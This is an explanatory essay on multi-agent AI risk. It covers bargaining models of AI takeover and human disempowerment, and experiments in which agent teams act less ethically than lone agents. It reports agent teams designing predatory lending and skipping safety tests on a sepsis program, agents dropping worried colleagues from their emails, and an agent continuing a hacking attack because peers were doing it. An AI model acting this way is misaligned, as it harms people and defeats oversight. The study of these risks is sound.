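| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 100 | 0 to 20 |

In the second row, humans are useful allies but still get nothing. A can threaten to join them and take 40, so B has to leave A at least 40, and A has to leave B at least 40 for the same reason. A and B can meet both demands without giving humans anything. Their alliance becomes unstable only if humans and one AI system could seize more than half the prize.

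In the last row, 20 units of the prize depend on human cooperation, perhaps because humans do useful work or could destroy resources if attacked. Humans might then get up to 20, but no more, because A and B can get 80 without them. Humans could also get nothing, because stability doesn't determine how the parties divide the extra 20.

These examples assume that neither AI system cares about humans. If A did, it might reject a deal that left humans with nothing, even for a large share of its own. The examples also hold each party's strength fixed. Humans could move from the first row to the third as AI systems improved, so an early alliance would protect them only if their partner kept its promises later.

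### Whether trade would make humans worth keeping

Humans could improve their position by giving AI systems more to gain from dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them.

One argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and an AI system of roughly comparable power. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't enforce it.

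Salib and Goldstein propose making many small trades possible. People might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. This makes peaceful trade an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking as well. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that humans and AI systems might both have a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would help persuade AI systems that humans intend to trade.

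The calculation ignores discounting. Discounting could mean that no number of trades is enough, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. With a discount factor of δ per trade, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, it is worth 3,000.

Victory might also bring lasting gains instead of a fixed prize, as in the earlier elimination example. If the winner got 4 per round, trades worth 3 would never be enough to keep the peace.

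Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing left to offer, but they think comparative advantage could delay this for a long time. For example, an AI system with the goal of finding prime numbers might be better than people at maintaining its servers but still pay people to do it, to free its own capacity for mathematics. They also note that AI systems can copy themselves, so such a system might not be short of time the way a busy person is.

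Even if human labour kept some value, an AI system could gain more by taking people's resources than by leaving people to work with them. *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI* considers when a stronger party would gain by taking someone's property. At first glance, it would gain if the property's value minus the cost of stealing it exceeded the value of what the owner could produce with it. If a person produces 3 using land and energy worth 10 to an AI system, and stealing them costs 5, the system gains 5 by taking them and loses the 3 the person would have produced, for a net gain of 2. It would leave the person alone only if stealing cost more than 7.

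Salib and Goldstein's basic model has only one AI player. Two AI systems could also trade with each other, so humans' value to them would depend on what humans added to that trade, as in the last row of the table. Salib and Goldstein worry that an AI system that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might lose its incentive to keep the peace. They would therefore not give AI systems rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

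### Whether one law could protect everyone

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares a future with vastly more capable AI to a foreign country where one might retire. Retirees don't need the inhabitants to share their values or want their skills, as long as the inhabitants respect their property. Hanson argues that humans could likewise live comfortably on what they owned if AI systems kept the peace with them through the same law that the systems used among themselves.

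AI systems would have a reason to protect humans if they couldn't exclude us from the law without weakening it for themselves. For example, a system that owns 100 units of property and would gain 5 from sharing out human property should object if the precedent raises its risk of losing everything it owns by more than 5 percentage points. A weak system might well fear that its property would be taken next.

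A strong system would be in less danger, and AI systems might all expect to be safe under a clear rule that protected them but not humans. The colonial powers followed such a rule when they respected one another's claims to land but not the claims of the people who already lived on it.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson proposes that humans and AI systems live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both and the line between them matters less. If they owned the same companies, for instance, a coalition couldn't seize the human shares without threatening the business of some of its own members. But this would protect people only while the AI owners couldn't cheaply buy them out or separate their shares.

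## Whether aligning each system separately is enough

Even if developers make every AI system do what its own user or developer wants, the world might not be safe. Bargaining theory gives one reason for doubt, since loyal systems can inherit their owners' disputes and fight even when a deal would suit both sides. Loyal systems might also cause a disaster without fighting, through competition or through the way they divide up their work.

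### One person and one system, or many of each

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and classify cases by how many people and how many systems are involved. In single/single delegation, one person, or an institution united enough to count as one, hands a task to one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many systems. Most technical safety research at the time dealt with the single/single case.

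Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful system would stay in that category for long. Its creators could make money by selling copies, rival groups would try to reproduce it, and outsiders would want a share of control. The creators might also disagree about how to use it.

Some dangers could arise from the combined work of several groups. Suppose one group runs an AI system that lacks a crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm, adopts it and becomes too powerful to stop. Neither group built a dangerous system or tried to align the combination.

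People might handle such problems through ordinary politics. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But trading algorithms run by competing firms produced the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which none of the firms intended. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent future AI will follow. They argue for developing technical solutions in advance, because doing so may prevent the outcomes that pessimists fear.

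### Competition that continues whoever takes part

Critch later told a story about how loyal systems might lead to extinction. Companies hand more and more of their management to AI because automated firms negotiate and produce faster. These firms trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and energy, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

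Critch calls the competitive pressure in this story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter which agents fill the roles. If one company slows down to consult its board, a faster company takes its business. Replacing any one system with a better-behaved one would therefore change very little.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the systems in the story seem to be misaligned in the ordinary way. He argued that if oxygen were running out, an AI system that served a company's shareholders would put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories. He also asked why competition would stop a company from serving its shareholders at all.

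An aligned company can grow as fast as a rival that reinvests everything, because it can do the same for now and let its shareholders decide later how to spend the proceeds. If it instead spent some of its profits on their welfare, it might grow by 9 per cent a year while its rival grew by 10 per cent. Starting from the same size, the rival would be about 1.6 times as large after 50 years and about 96 times as large after 500, so companies that look after people would seem bound to disappear. Christiano is more worried about insecure property rights and wars between blocs, which could stop people from ever collecting the proceeds.

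Critch responds that competition also affects how closely people can supervise their systems. For example, a board lets its automated chief executive act without checking in because rival boards have done the same. The executive follows its instructions faithfully, but makes many trade-offs the board would rather not face. The boards would all prefer that everyone slowed down, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which remains even if each executive is loyal to its board.

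He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Suppose an executive has a 0.9999 probability of making each decision as its board would wish. Over a million independent decisions, it will make about 100 that the board would reject, and the chance that it makes none is practically zero. These mistakes aren't catastrophic if they are small and scattered, but they are more worrying if competition pushes them all towards production and away from people.

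Critch accepts that his story describes a failure to bargain, so the remaining disagreement is about whether aligned systems would overcome that failure. Their owners could ask them to negotiate a slowdown, or to design successors that cooperate better. This seems a good plan if people try it early. Critch expects it to fail unless there is much more research on bargaining between AI systems. It would also be harder to carry out once the companies no longer needed anything from their boards.

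### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of national output for more than a century.

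If AI takes over that work, most people can no longer earn a share of what the economy produces through wages. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their new wealth to influence the state, which makes it harder for the state to protect people's economic position. Anyone who resists the change is at a disadvantage against those who don't. In the worst case, AI systems use land and energy so productively that people can no longer afford enough of either to live. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

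Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. This is most convincing when there are few designers. If a handful of companies own all the loyal systems, everyone else may lose influence even though the technology works as planned. Christiano's question applies again if everyone has a loyal system, because those systems could warn people about what was happening and help them organise.

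People might not want to listen. In a milder version of the scenario, they live well on investments or public payments while decisions pass to AI, and economic growth hides the change. Kulveit and colleagues count this too as an enormous loss of human potential, but it is harder to call it an existential catastrophe if the resulting future is still good.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted during gradual disempowerment. A financial crash or a political backlash might interrupt that progress and give people a chance to reverse course.

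It may also be unclear who should align the systems as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues think general capability might appear first in a network of more limited agents, which they call a "patchwork" AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any task people routinely do). A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody would release a patchwork, which could emerge quite suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks.

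They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Some members might be people, hired for narrow jobs by agents that set the objectives. The hypothesis matters less if single models become fully general first. It is about where capability might appear, so it doesn't establish that the network would do harm.

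### When a team divides up a task

Experiments show that an agent's good behaviour may not carry over to a team, even when all its members have the same goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten involved giving business advice in situations modelled on conduct that US regulators had penalised. The other two involved writing software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

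In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. Its data showed that poorer and minority customers were especially profitable, because they often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to exploit them and proposed fairer products. A team of agents running the same model proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to help defend the practice to regulators.

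Across the ten business tasks, teams running Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. An AI grader gave these scores, but human raters also judged the teams' proposals to be less ethical. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap. The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
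|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. Other agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

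Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in OpenAI's GPT models, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found no clear trend among five Claude models towards better models solving the problem, although the results for Opus 4.5 might suggest one. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In their version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and every missed case is fatal. They asked for a program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000.

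No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between money and lives. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't tell how a model will behave in one kind of team from how it behaves when working alone, or even from how it behaves in another kind of team.

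Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would let patients die, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

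Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

The researchers had agents review one another's work, told the reviewers to look for safety problems, and gave the team a group chat, but none of these reliably helped. Combining two other measures worked best. The manager wrote down safety requirements for the whole program, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agent's standard with every model on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short on the news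 task.

Appointing a safety lead gives one agent the view of the whole task that a lone agent already has. A company can do this for a team of agents it owns but not for its competitors' systems, so failures in dividing up a shared task look much easier to repair than failures between agents with conflicting objectives.

### When agents with separate goals share a resource

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose objectives did conflict. The researchers had four copies of one model each manage a household's electricity and told each copy to keep its own household supplied. Each household generated some energy by day, needed more at night, and could draw the difference from a shared reserve. The agents couldn't communicate.

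The reserve partly refilled itself every day, fastest when it was half full. The households together needed 11 kWh from it each night. When the reserve could replace 11 kWh or more a day, the agents sustained it. In the harshest of the main conditions, it could replace at most 9.17 kWh a day, and the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. As a result, the households had to buy most of their backup power in the second half of the game.

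They could have avoided this with a small cut in electricity use. The shortfall was 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per household. Ignoring wear on the reserve, each household could have covered its share by cutting its nightly use of 10 kWh by about 5 per cent.

Selfishness alone doesn't account for the outcome. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.95 per round would preserve the reserve, because they would need it later. The language models' results looked more like those of households with a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.92. The agents behaved as if they were impatient as well as selfish, though they may have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but did not help GPT or Grok.

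This weakens the experiment as evidence against aligning systems one at a time. The agents harmed the group and also did their own assigned jobs badly, and a more far-sighted agent might have done its job without emptying the reserve. The models were fairly small, and the researchers gave them no way to make an agreement. The experiment does show that checking each decision separately would miss the problem, since no single request for electricity looks harmful.

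### Whether the systems were aligned to begin with

Großmann uses results like these to argue that AI safety can't consist of verifying that each model is aligned, for three reasons. First, people's values conflict and change, partly because of AI itself, so there is no fixed target. Second, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, although narrow tasks may allow such guarantees. Third, alignment does not "compose", meaning that even systems that are each aligned can form a harmful whole.

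One of Großmann's examples is software that tells police where to patrol. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, so software that learns from their reports sends even more officers to the same place. This can happen even if every report is accurate. In another example, an AI system helps a group of hackers by explaining an unfamiliar program, interpreting its logs and adapting some code. Each request is permissible, but together the answers make an attack possible.

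These cases support the modest claim that well-behaved systems can do harm. They are weaker evidence about extinction, and Großmann concedes that the studies of groups don't prove the stronger claim either. The studies define alignment differently, and none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A perfectly aligned programmer on the sepsis team would presumably have tested the finished program, and a perfectly aligned consultant would not have dropped a worried colleague from its emails. Each agent may have had flaws that only became visible in a group.

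But the same flaws are a problem for anyone who hopes to approve systems by testing them individually. Nobody knows how to build a perfectly aligned agent, and Opus 4.1 looked much better alone than it did in a team. Even if perfect alignment would be enough, knowing that could be of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Part of the dispute also depends on when we decide what a system was supposed to do. If we call a system misaligned whenever it contributes to a disaster, then by definition aligned systems can't cause one. Großmann argues for fixing the target in advance. Critch's automated executives could then count as aligned, because their boards told them to move faster. On Christiano's view they look misaligned, because no board wanted the result. The two views partly describe the same events in different words, but on the first the remedy is better agreements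 between boards, and on the second it is executives that refuse to follow an instruction their boards will regret.

### Governance or technical research

Some alignment researchers accept that interactions between AI systems could be dangerous but deny that this calls for a different kind of alignment research. They take alignment to mean making sure an AI system isn't working against its user, and they see conflicts between users as a matter for governance, which has always had to deal with many parties. By analogy, if engineered diseases turned out to be a greater threat than AI, more people should work on biosecurity, but alignment researchers' task would stay the same.

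This reply is persuasive about Critch's competing boards, whose problem is that they can't agree to slow down, but less persuasive about the teams. A researcher may be confident that one copy of a system is safe but not that a thousand copies working together are, and the results with Mythos Preview show how different the two cases can be. A rival could also threaten a system with something far more extreme than anything it met in testing. Both possibilities change what alignment researchers need to test, even if alignment keeps its narrow meaning.

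Critch would put more effort into existing fields, such as multi-agent machine learning, fairness, and methods for combining many people's preferences, and he doesn't call this work alignment. His disagreement with the alignment researchers is therefore mostly about which work is most urgent.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think engineers could do much of this work. People design the rules under which AI agents interact, including who can message whom, what each agent can see, how much it remembers and who moves first. Researchers can change one rule at a time to find out which ones lead to collusion or other harmful behaviour. The paper cites work on collusion in which prompt instructions could fail when agents had an incentive to ignore them, while rules enforced from outside reduced collusion.

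Somebody still has to enforce those rules. Within one company, the developer can do it. Between rival companies, the rules will protect people only if every important system has to follow them, and a company that gains by leaving its agents unrestricted has little reason to adopt them voluntarily. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe making a patchwork AGI safe as closer to governing a system than to aligning a single agent, though engineers would have to build most of the safeguards they propose.
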